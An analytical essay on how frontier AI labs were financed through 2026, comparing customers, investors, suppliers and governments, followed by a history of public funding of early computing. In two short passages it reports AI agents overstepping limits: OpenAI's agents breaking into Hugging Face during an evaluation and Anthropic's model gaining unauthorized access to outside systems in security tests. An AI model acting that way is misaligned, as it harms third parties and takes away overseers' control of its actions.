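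The same filing reported an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year but a net loss of $80.7 billion, mostly from the non-cash revaluation of convertible notes. For example, an investor might lend a lab $1 billion with the right to swap the loan later for 1 percent of the company. If the company is worth $100 billion, the lab owes the investor shares worth $1 billion. If its value rises to $250 billion, the lab owes shares worth $2.5 billion and reports the extra $1.5 billion as a loss. Changes like this, on notes and similar contracts, made up $72.4 billion of Anthropic's net loss, and Franzen found another $8.7 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments.

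OpenAI depends much more on investors. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Its adjusted costs were therefore $20.9 billion, and customers covered a little under half of them, up from about 40 percent in the second quarter.

The adjusted figures leave out some expenses. OpenAI's excludes $2.6 billion in stock compensation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Anthropic's also excludes stock compensation, along with the cost of matching employees' charitable donations.

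| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Adjusted costs ($bn) | Share covered by customers | Full operating costs ($bn) | Share covered by customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17.0 | 14.4 | 118% | 17.5 | 97% |
| OpenAI | 10.0 | 20.9 | 48% | 23.5 | 43% |

*Anthropic's adjusted costs follow from its reported margin of 15 percent. OpenAI's full costs add only its share pay to the adjusted figure.*

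The two labs also count sales differently. Anthropic's revenue includes the cut that cloud companies keep when they sell Claude. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI counts only its own share of some partners' sales and has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. The difference matters for comparing the labs' size but has little effect on the share of costs that customers cover. The cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Claude they sold in 2025. If they still do, and about half of Anthropic's sales go through them, removing their cut from both revenue and costs would shrink third-quarter revenue by 8 percent but lower the share of costs that customers cover by less than one percentage point.

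None of these measures includes the compute that a lab has promised to buy in later years, and customers have committed to very little future spending. Anthropic had $13.8 billion of signed but undelivered sales at the end of September, according to Sacra, which is less than one quarter's revenue. So although customers are paying for current models, investors and suppliers are taking most of the risk on future ones.

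Some customers may also be spending investors' money. A startup that buys Claude with venture capital counts as a customer in Anthropic's accounts, even if the startup's own sales could never cover the bill.

### Who the customers are

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. In the year to September, about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each, up from 950 a year earlier. Together they supplied 74 percent of revenue, and the rest came from roughly 40 million smaller customers. Only about a fifth of revenue comes from subscriptions. The rest comes from usage-based charges, so customers can cut that spending at any time.

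OpenAI began with consumers and has more than 100 million paying users. Businesses and consumers each supply about half of its revenue, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, puts the business share at more than half, after it doubled in the third quarter.

| Source of revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | At least 74% | About half |
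| Consumers and small customers | Up to 26% | About half |
| Advertisers | None | About 2% |

*OpenAI's advertising share compares ad sales in August with total sales in September, both at annual rates, and overlaps with the other rows.*

OpenAI started showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Sam Altman had once called them a "last resort". By August, the ads were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Advertisers therefore have little influence over either lab so far.

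A few large customers have more influence. Anthropic's top five customers supplied about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although none supplied more than 10 percent. In 2025, two unnamed customers each supplied 12 percent. Losing one of the top five would hurt Anthropic, but at its current growth rate it would probably replace the sales within a few months.

The cloud companies are harder to replace. They handled 11 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, and they still handle nearly half (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). They can see Anthropic's prices and contract terms, and they sell rival models to the same buyers. A supplier that rents chips to a lab can therefore also influence how many customers the lab gets.

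Some customers want things that a lab shouldn't sell them. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. That comes to between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion over nine months, more than the company's operating loss for the period. Some of these customers may have done nothing more dangerous than resell their access, but a lab can still lose this much revenue by enforcing its own rules.

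### Do safer labs sell more?

Surveys seem to give the optimists only weak support. In 2024, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, asked 600 people who buy technology for US companies about AI. When explaining why they had switched models, 46 percent mentioned security and safety, slightly more than mentioned price or performance. But the survey combined security and safety in one answer, so buyers worried about leaked documents and buyers worried about engineered viruses would both have chosen it. I'd guess far more were worried about leaks. Buyers can also say they care about safety without spending anything on it.

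Buyers' behavior after something goes wrong is more telling. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation in August, so customers had weeks to react before the quarter ended. OpenAI's sales still grew by almost 50 percent that quarter. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. Anthropic grew by 47 percent, so customers did not visibly leave one lab for the other.

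This is only one incident, and OpenAI might have grown even faster without it. Cautious buyers also had no obvious alternative, since Anthropic disclosed in its filing that its own model had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. Reports in December that OpenAI's growth had stalled could reflect a delayed reaction to the incident, or just stronger competition.

The optimists' best evidence is probably that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from the corporate card company Ramp cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The publicity from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon weeks earlier may have helped, but Landymore attributes its lead among businesses to its coding tools. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its filing that customers may delay or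 cancel purchases because of the dispute, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Buyers respond to price and quality. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and to an impressive new model from OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Many companies use both labs and move work to whichever has the better model that month. Michael Levine, the finance chief of the digital-asset company Fireblocks, told Axios, "You can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space".

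Buyers who switch this quickly could leave a lab for being careless, but they also leave labs for being slow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that Brockman made "time-discounted revenue" the company's "north star" in a memo. Discounting makes a dollar of sales this year count for more than a dollar next year, so a lab that judges itself this way will find any delay more expensive, including one for testing.

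Some safeguards even put buyers off. Mowshowitz also blames the slow quarter on the data-retention terms of Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. A lab that keeps records of what customers ask can check them for signs of misuse, but a law firm or hospital may not be allowed to use a model on those terms. Anthropic sells the same model as Mythos, with different safeguards, to approved customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences, presumably because the ordinary safeguards got in the way of their work.

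Insurers could in theory give labs the safety incentive that buyers don't. A company that insures a lab against accidents has a reason to inspect it and to charge more if it finds poor testing. But the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. They would have no reason to reduce the risks they exclude. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. An insurer that does sell coverage will care about damage only up to the policy's limit.

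### Why buyers pay for their own safety

Suppose a company is about to spend $1 million on a model and can choose between two labs. A leak would cost the company $10 million, and one lab's better privacy cuts the chance of a leak from 2 percent to 1 percent. The company should be willing to pay up to $100,000 extra for that lab's model.

The other lab has cut the chance of a public disaster that would do $100 billion of damage, also from 2 percent to 1 percent. This is worth $1 billion to the world. If the company would bear a millionth of the damage, its own expected gain is $1,000. It gets that $1,000 even if it doesn't buy from the careful lab, as long as enough other customers do. A million companies in the same position might all agree that the safeguards are worth paying for, but each still has a reason to let the others pay.

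Economists call this a public good problem. It can arise even when buyers are unselfish and well informed, but poor information makes it worse. A company can test whether a model gets its invoices right, but it can't easily test whether the lab could stop someone from stealing the model, or what the model does inside the lab before it goes on sale. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so customers would have learned nothing about the danger from using ChatGPT.

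The labs' argument is still partly right, because some safety work protects both the buyer and the public. An agent that ignores its instructions may destroy its owner's files or someone else's. Training it to follow instructions reduces both risks, and a business will pay for that. This overlap should grow as companies give agents longer tasks and more access to their systems. The overlap is much smaller for safeguards against helping a customer build a weapon, because the paying customer wants that help.

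Liability law could widen the overlap. Anthropic says in its filing that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization that uses it, and whether contracts that limit liability will hold up. If courts made businesses pay for the harm their agents do to others, those businesses would have a reason to ask labs for better evidence of safety and pay for it. Their liability, like a lab's, would be limited to what they could pay, so this would work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes.

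## What the accounts show, lab by lab

Investors appear to pay for frontier AI if you count funding rounds, but cloud companies appear to if you count data centers. A fair comparison of the five claims requires the same kind of figure for every funder and lab.

The latest period for which most labs have results is January to September 2026. Anthropic's November share sales should be considered separately because they raised more money in a week than the lab had in the previous nine months.

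A funding commitment, contingent or not, should count as payment only once the lab has received the cash. Google can tie $30 billion of its promised funding for Anthropic to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The targets are blacked out in the published contract. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that at the end of July, Amazon had yet to pay $15 billion of the funding it had promised Anthropic.

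Each investor also has to belong to one type. A company that sells a lab chips or cloud services is a strategic investor here, even if it wants a good return. SoftBank is a financial investor, and MGX and GIC are state funds. When a supplier's investment comes back to it as rent, the two payments should be shown separately and not added together.

### Anthropic has spent little of what it raised

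Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by mid-2026 and had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count. Tully puts its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, perhaps because the two counted different kinds of investment. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, ranks Anthropic third in cash among companies that aren't banks, behind Google and Berkshire Hathaway.

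Anthropic's revenue from the start of 2023 through June 2026 adds up to $21.3 billion, based on the figures in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). We can use these figures to estimate how much of Anthropic's spending its customers have covered.

| Anthropic, up to June 2026 ($bn) | With $131bn on hand | With $122bn on hand |
|---|---|---|
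| Raised from investors | 141 | 141 |
| Investors' money spent | 10 | 19 |
| Revenue from customers | 21 | 21 |
| *Total spent* | *31* | *40* |
| *Customers' share of spending* | *68%* | *53%* |

*Treats revenue as cash, ignores interest and assumes that Anthropic spent its customers' money first.*

Investors therefore supplied about 87 percent of the money Anthropic had ever received, but customers paid for more than half of what it had spent. The second figure depends heavily on the assumption that customers' money is spent first. One could equally assume that investors paid all the bills while customers' money accumulated. The table's assumption better reflects how much Anthropic needed investors, because sales alone could have covered most of its bills.

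Anthropic used to need investors' money much more. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on compute, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). A year later, compute took 55 percent of revenue. Tully calculates that the company had $3.45 billion left over in the first half of 2026 after paying for its operations and equipment, so on balance it spent investors' money only before 2026. Up to the end of 2025, customers had covered 18 to 27 percent of its spending.

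Anthropic's S-1 showed that most of the money it had raised was still in the bank. Before the filing, some analysts had missed this, including PitchBook, which wrote in June that Anthropic had "deployed" $126.8 billion of capital, about the total it had raised.

The unspent money still matters because it backs Anthropic's promises to pay its cloud suppliers. The company has to pay Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, and it can end a contract if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. After the November sales, Anthropic had roughly $240 billion to $250 billion, enough to cover about nine-tenths of those minimums without selling anything.

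"Investors pay" therefore describes Anthropic's early years well, but not 2026. It could become true again if revenue grows too slowly. Williams points out that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the planned spending on compute. Shareholders will cover any shortfall.

### What Anthropic's suppliers put in and get back

In November, Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of Anthropic shares in the private sale. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), AMD bought $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft each bought $1 billion, and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC bought $0.5 billion. Some of these companies will receive far more from Anthropic than they invested. Google's $10 billion is about 8 percent of Anthropic's minimum payments to Google. Broadcom's $1 billion is less than 1 percent of the roughly $125 billion in rent that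 Anthropic will owe it over five years.

Broadcom also lends to Anthropic. Under a March 2026 agreement, it will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips, so Anthropic receives no cash. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion rent bill deferred this way for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

This kind of loan is easy to overlook because a lab that pays its rent in notes keeps its cash and appears to have spent less. The published figures don't show how many notes Anthropic has issued. Cape Fear Advisors found that another company, which buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic, carries about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. The $141 billion that Anthropic raised doesn't include any of this borrowing.

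### OpenAI still needs outside money

OpenAI submitted a confidential S-1 in June but has not published it, so outsiders have to rely on leaks and on what its investors and suppliers disclose. Its revenue grew almost 50 percent in the third quarter to $10 billion, which implies about $6.7 billion in the second. If first-quarter revenue was between $5 billion and $6.7 billion, customers paid $22 billion to $23 billion over the nine months.

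Investors promised OpenAI $122 billion in March. Amazon has paid its full $50 billion. Nvidia's stock purchases this year were large enough to include the $30 billion it promised, but that doesn't prove it paid the whole sum. It is also unclear how much of SoftBank's $30 billion had arrived by September.

At its third-quarter rate of loss, OpenAI would use up the full $122 billion in about 11 quarters. It could probably survive for some time without new investors, but it could not easily meet its commitments to suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts for OpenAI, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms, and the total includes some "up to" amounts that OpenAI may never spend.

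Private investors may also be getting harder to persuade. OpenAI has lowered the valuation it is seeking from them to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That is still far above its March valuation of $852 billion.

### xAI and its rival's rent

SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 and reports xAI's results together with those of the social network X. This AI business had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the business lost $2.5 billion and accounted for $7.7 billion of SpaceX's $10.1 billion of capital expenditure. SpaceX's capital expenditure on AI was therefore more than nine times the AI business's revenue.

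SpaceX was funding xAI from its savings and borrowing as well as from the profits of Starlink, its satellite internet service. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* describes Starlink as effectively subsidizing xAI, but Starlink's profits weren't large enough to do this alone. SpaceX as a whole lost $4.3 billion in the first quarter, its cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion, and it had $29.1 billion of debt.

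Public shareholders then added $85.7 billion in June. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September, so at least $50 billion left the cash account in six months. We can't count all of that as spending on AI, because SpaceX also builds rockets and may have used some of the money to repay debt or buy securities that it lists separately from cash.

*SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue from SpaceX's AI business reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter, more than Starlink's. Much of this came from renting out computers. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with the full rate starting in July. At that rate, Anthropic paid $3.75 billion in the quarter, about half of the business's revenue.

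One of xAI's main funders is therefore a competing lab. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could lose half of its AI revenue within months if Anthropic found cheaper chips. Anthropic could lose access to more than 220,000 chips if its rival's owner ended the contract.

### Google DeepMind and Meta pay from other businesses

Alphabet and Meta don't publish what their frontier models cost to build, and they have no funding rounds to count. They fund the models mainly from advertising, which in 2024 made up about three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue and nearly all of Meta's.

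Nine months of capital expenditure at the top of this year's plans would be about $154 billion for Alphabet and about $109 billion for Meta. If between a tenth and a third of that went to frontier models, Alphabet spent $15 billion to $51 billion on equipment for them, and Meta $11 billion to $36 billion. These estimates are rough because they assume that fraction and leave out researchers' pay, but even the low end would put both companies among the biggest spenders on frontier AI.

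Both companies had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, so advertising no longer covers all their spending, and they paid for some of their equipment with savings or borrowing.

It's also hard to separate the lab from the business that supports it. Google puts its Gemini models into Search, and better models may help Meta choose which ads to show. So some of what looks like a subsidy is payment for a useful internal service, though there is no public figure for how much.

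### The labs side by side

| Cash received, January–September 2026 ($bn) | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI in SpaceX | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 22–23 | 33 | 9–16 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Parent company profits | None | None | Unknown | Perhaps 15–51* | Perhaps 11–36* |
| Strategic investors | 50–80 | At least 15 | Unknown | None | None |
| Financial investors | Up to 42 | 60–75 | Unknown part of 86 | None | None |
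| State funds | Under 12 | Perhaps 5–10 | At least 3 | None | None |
| Government contracts | Known: under 0.01 | Known: under 0.01 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Debt | Unknown | Up to 6, possibly none | Unknown part of SpaceX's debt | Unknown | Unknown |

*Asterisks mark equipment only, including any part paid for with savings or debt. Purchases of existing public shares don't count as funding. Undisclosed investments by suppliers could raise the strategic row, and OpenAI's financial row may include some state money. xAI's customer figure assumes that second-quarter revenue fell between that of the first and third quarters. Government contracts overlap with customers.*

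Anthropic's published debt is $6.2 billion, which is also the principal of the convertible notes that Amazon still held before the listing. These may be the same debt, in which case Anthropic had almost no ordinary loans. Amazon has no reason to ask for repayment, since the notes convert into shares that were worth $152.8 billion at the offer price.

The government row may also leave out some support for xAI. SpaceX launches satellites and astronauts for the US government, and income from that work can help pay for chips. But the government would presumably buy those launches even if SpaceX had no AI lab.

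### The ranking depends on the meaning of paying

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have figures good enough for a ranking. The funding column below assumes that OpenAI had received its whole March round by September.

| OpenAI and Anthropic together | Share of money received, January–September | Share of operating costs, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | About 20% | 66% |
| Strategic investors | At least 35% | |
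| Financial investors | 37–43% | |
| State funds | 2–8% | |
| *All investors together* | *About 80%* | *34%* |

*Operating costs include pay in shares. Some of the financial investors' share may belong to suppliers that did not disclose what they invested.*

Financial investors are the largest source of gross inflows, or close to it, followed by suppliers and then customers. Investors' lead is large if we include Anthropic's public offering in November.

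Customers ultimately bear most of the cost at OpenAI and Anthropic, covering $27 billion of the two labs' $41 billion in operating costs in the third quarter. They covered nearly all of Anthropic's costs but less than half of OpenAI's. Part of that $41 billion was profit for suppliers, so the resources the labs used cost less than that to provide. At Google DeepMind and Meta, the parent companies' shareholders bear most of the cost, at least until the models earn it back.

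The pivotal funder varies more from lab to lab. Anthropic has enough cash to manage if any one investor left, but losing Google's or Amazon's computers would force it to change its plans at once. OpenAI depends on its suppliers in the same way, and it would also have to shrink its plans if investors stopped believing in its growth, well before its money ran out. At Google DeepMind and Meta, the parent company could end the work by itself, as SpaceX could at xAI. Anthropic, a rival, also has some power over xAI's budget because of the rent it pays.

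### Judging the five claims

Cloud and chip companies are the most important source of upfront money. They provided at least 44 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in their three big rounds this year. Anthropic's share sales in November lowered that figure to about 36 percent, even after the cloud and chip companies bought another $26 billion of shares. These companies also pay for most of the data centers before any lab uses them. They expect the labs' customers to repay them, and at Anthropic this has begun.

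Investors seeking a return are covering OpenAI's losses, and they funded Anthropic before 2026. They also bear much of the risk on future models. But the amounts they invest are a poor measure of what AI costs today, since Anthropic has spent almost none of the money from its latest rounds.

Military and civilian agencies pay far less for frontier AI than private customers do, even with a generous allowance for sales through contractors. Their known direct payments are tiny.

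Sovereign funds supplied perhaps 2 to 10 percent of the capital that OpenAI and Anthropic raised between January and September. Nothing in the 2026 accounts suggests that either lab depended on this money.

Customers are the most likely source of the money for the models people use now. The claim that they pay for these models is strong for Anthropic, about half true for OpenAI and mostly untestable for the other labs. It is weaker for the next generation of models, because customers have promised to buy very little in advance.

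### Three ways to get a much bigger number

Adding an investment to the capital expenditure it funds counts the same money twice. Suppose Google buys $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, Anthropic pays the $10 billion back to rent computing from Google, and Google uses it to buy chips. A newspaper could report $10 billion of investment, $10 billion of cloud sales and $10 billion of capital expenditure, but Google has bought only $10 billion of chips.

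Funding rounds can cause a similar problem. *Anthropic at $965b valuation after latest funding* (Kavanagh, 2026) points out that cloud companies had already promised their share of Anthropic's May round. Anyone who counted those promises in April would have counted the same money again in May. Customer revenue can overlap too. Anthropic's customers pay Anthropic, which pays SpaceX, so adding the two labs' revenue counts some of the same dollars twice.

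People often mistake a contract's ceiling for a payment when discussing the Pentagon's $200 million agreements, but the error is more misleading with computing contracts, where the sums are thousands of times larger. Estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $630 billion to $900 billion, partly because writers include different contracts. AIStockWire's total is $671.5 billion, of which it classes $441.7 billion as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. Even the non-cancellable part covers spending in future years, whereas Anthropic's compute costs in the third quarter of 2026 were $9.9 billion.

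Treating all data-center spending as model development is probably the biggest mistake. SpaceX had $7.7 billion of AI capital expenditure in the first quarter, but we can't assume that it all went into xAI's Grok models, because by the summer Anthropic was using a large share of SpaceX's computers to train or serve Claude. The same machines can switch within a day from developing one lab's model to serving another lab's customers, and capital expenditure figures don't separate the two uses.

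## Who paid for earlier computing, and what they asked for

Private funders pay for nearly all frontier AI today, but the US government paid for most early computing. People who want the state to fund AI often cite this history, arguing that the military financed computers, chips and the internet when private investors would not, and that the results were safer and more open because the funders didn't need a quick profit.

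They are mostly right about the money, at least until the mid-1960s, but only partly right about the rest. Military buyers paid generously for equipment that wouldn't fail and often shared what they learned, but they did so when it served their own needs.

### SAGE and IBM

The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first American electronic digital computer, which began running in 1945. Over the next fifteen years, government supplied about three-quarters of the field's funding, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The sums were small at first, about $15 million to $20 million in 1950.

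The Air Force's SAGE system followed. Its computers combined radar signals from land, ships and aircraft so that operators could track Soviet bombers. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led the design and IBM built the machines. By the time the Air Force finished installing 23 centers in 1963, SAGE had cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion. IBM earned more than $500 million from it and had 7,000 to 8,000 employees on the project at its peak.

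Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and about 35 percent in 1963. Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011) cites an estimate that federal money covered 59 percent of computer research at seven large firms between 1949 and 1959. According to Flamm's *Creating the Computer* (1988), the first commercial computers were copies or adaptations of military ones.

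IBM would probably have built computers without the Air Force, but later and more cautiously. It already had factories, salespeople and customers from its punched-card business. But when it planned the 650, its first big commercial success, it expected the government to buy 50 of the 250 machines it hoped to sell, and that expectation influenced its decision to go ahead. It eventually sold 1,800. IBM's head, Thomas Watson Jr., wanted SAGE so badly that he agreed to build a factory for it before he had a contract, according to History of Computer Communications.

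The Air Force mainly asked for a system that never stopped, so each center had two computers, one running and one on standby. The Air Force asked much less of the researchers. Norman Taylor, an engineer who helped design SAGE, recalled that his group paid for a large new memory with research money: "We didn't tell anybody what it was for; we didn't have to."

The armed forces also spread the technology on purpose. They circulated the plans for a computer they had funded at Princeton, and laboratories around the country built their own versions. According to Mowery, they did this because they believed they needed a large computer industry. The British and Soviet militaries, also in the Cold War, shared much less, so military funding alone doesn't explain the openness.

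Government became less important as businesses bought more computers. Flamm's *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* puts the federal share of funding for computer makers' research at about 60 percent in the 1950s, a third by the mid-1960s, 22 percent in 1975 and 0.4 percent in 1997.

### Chips that couldn't be allowed to fail

An integrated circuit, or chip, combines several transistors on one piece of silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented it in 1958, mostly with the company's own money. The military's main contribution came afterward, as a customer. Mowery compares the prospect of its orders to a prize. The economist John Tilton published these figures in 1971:

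| Year | Government purchases of US chips ($m) | Other purchases ($m) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

*Tilton estimated the government purchases for 1962 to 1964. Other purchases are total US shipments minus the government's.*

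Government purchases grew every year, but private purchases grew faster. Another series that Mowery reproduces shows a lower government share in 1965, at 55 percent, but the same 36 percent in 1969, followed by a fall to 10 percent by 1978. The early government orders helped create the private market because the cost of making these devices fell 20 to 30 percent each time total output doubled.

The Apollo and Minuteman II programs did the most to set quality standards for chips. The Apollo guidance computer used about 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, and by 1965 the Minuteman II nuclear missile had overtaken it as the largest user.

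A Minuteman missile had to be ready to launch at the first sign of an attack, so parts of its electronics might run continuously for years. Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* (2000), which reprints a report from 1960, describes a plan to make components about 100 times more reliable. The contractor in charge, Autonetics, planned to station its own specialists in every supplier's factory. It gave each part a serial number and recorded how the supplier had made it.

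Apollo's engineers could test every chip and remove the ones that failed, but this wouldn't remove chips with a hidden defect, such as slow corrosion, that would fail only after months of use. *The Application of Failure Analysis in Procuring and Screening of Integrated Circuits* (Hanley, Partridge and Hall, 1965) explains this problem in detail.

The engineers solved this by using the failed chips as evidence about the ones that passed. Chips arrived in lots of up to 5,000. The engineers heated and cooled them, spun them at 20,000 times the force of gravity, baked them for a week at 150°C and ran them for another week. Then they worked out the cause of each failure. If it was a defect that testing reliably catches, they could use the rest of the lot. But if testing usually misses that kind of defect, even a few failures suggested that many of the remaining chips had it too, and the engineers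 could reject the whole lot.

One supplier's chips failed at a rate of no more than 0.0018 percent per thousand hours, with 90 percent confidence. A computer with 4,000 such chips would lose at most about one chip in 19 months of running nonstop. Chips from two other suppliers, built to the same general design, kept failing in use. A supplier whose quality stayed poor lost its place on the approved list until it improved.

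After one factory restarted production in late 1964, the program accepted several lots even though they showed the hidden kind of defect, because its staff weren't yet sure where to set the limits. Chips from some of those lots had failed by the time Hanley and colleagues wrote their paper.

In the simple model of lab safety incentives, buyers like these raise trust revenue, the extra sales a company earns by taking care. They could do this because they bought almost all the output and would suffer from the failures themselves. Hanley and colleagues found that rejecting lots in this way cost a manufacturer about as much as standard sample testing. Full military control was much more expensive. *IC Failure Rate Information for The Department of Defense* (undated) puts the price of some military chips at fifteen times that of commercial chips with the same function, mainly because of the extra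 control and testing.

Chip makers supplied the kind of safety the Air Force paid for, which was reliability. That didn't necessarily make the chips safe for the public, because better electronics made a Minuteman missile more likely to work and therefore more likely to destroy a city.

The Pentagon's influence faded as its share of the market fell. By the 1970s its specially tested chips often lagged behind commercial ones. In 1980 it started VHSIC, a program to catch up, which it expected to take six years and cost just over $200 million. The program took ten years, cost nearly $900 million and failed to meet its goals. A similar attempt to make the whole industry adopt Ada, a military programming language that Flamm calls "the Latin of computer languages", also went badly.

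### ARPA and the internet

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) is the best case for long-term public funding. It opened a computing office in 1962, and by 1965 the office had a $15 million budget, far more than any other agency spent on computing research. The office's directors came from universities and research laboratories, and ARPA's head valued scientific merit above immediate military use. The office supported time-sharing (letting many people use one computer at once), computer graphics and networking for years before most of this work had a commercial market.

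In 1968 ARPA hired the engineering company Bolt Beranek and Newman, for about $1 million, to build the switching computers for the ARPANET, a network that at first linked four research sites. The researchers wrote their technical proposals as notes called Requests for Comments. Anyone on the project could answer them, and outsiders could soon read and use them. ARPA also paid to have the internet's basic protocols added to a version of the Unix operating system that universities could get cheaply, whereas a company selling a network would have had good reasons to keep its protocols private.

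Much of this openness probably came from who received the money. Academics build their careers on publishing, and federal agencies paid for 65 to 75 percent of mathematics and computer research at US universities in the late twentieth century, by Flamm's count. The Pentagon funded some of the country's most open computing research, but over the same decades its National Security Agency (NSA) paid companies to develop faster computers for breaking codes, and much of that work was secret.

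Public funders weren't always patient, either. In 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct connection to a military function, and ARPA had to justify its projects in more practical terms. Some of its later projects also failed. Flamm cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, an expensive program in advanced computing and AI that left few results.

The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, took over connecting universities in the 1980s. It paid for a national backbone and limited its use to research and education. A university group called Merit built the backbone with IBM and the telephone company MCI. Companies that wanted to carry commercial traffic built their own networks, and in April 1995 the foundation shut down its backbone and left the work to these commercial networks. Private companies have owned most of the internet since,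 but the protocols stayed public, so no owner could easily lock the others out.

### Bell Labs and the 1956 decree

Telephone customers paid for Bell Labs, the most productive industrial laboratory of the period. Its owner, AT&T, controlled 98 percent of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones. AT&T funded research through a charge on the revenue of most of its local telephone companies, with state regulators' approval, according to the National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). Because customers had no alternative provider, this funding lasted almost sixty years. The inventions it paid for included the transistor and the solar cell.

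The arrangement resembles the way advertising pays for Google DeepMind, except that regulators limited AT&T's profits and had a say in what it charged.

The transistor is a clear case of a military funder making a technology more open. Bell Labs' managers worried at first that the military would classify it, and in 1948 they gave senior officers a private demonstration, partly to find out whether it would. The officers let them publish. The armed forces then encouraged Bell to teach other companies about the transistor, and paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a 1951 conference on it.

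The Pentagon had the opposite effect on patents, at least indirectly. In 1949 the Justice Department accused AT&T of shutting out competitors and sued to separate it from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for weapons research and lobbied hard against a break-up. In January 1956 the government agreed to a settlement that let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to stay out of other industries and let almost anyone use its 7,820 existing patents for free.

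*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by comparing Bell's patents with other patents from the same year and technical field that inventors had previously cited equally often. The two groups were cited at similar rates until 1954. Other companies then began citing Bell's patents more, and over five years their citations were 17 percent higher than the comparison would predict. Young companies, small companies and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase.

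Citations are only a rough sign that one invention built on another, and patent examiners add some of them. But the timing fits, because the increase began in 1955, after AT&T had offered to license its patents, and ended around the time the average patent in the study expired.

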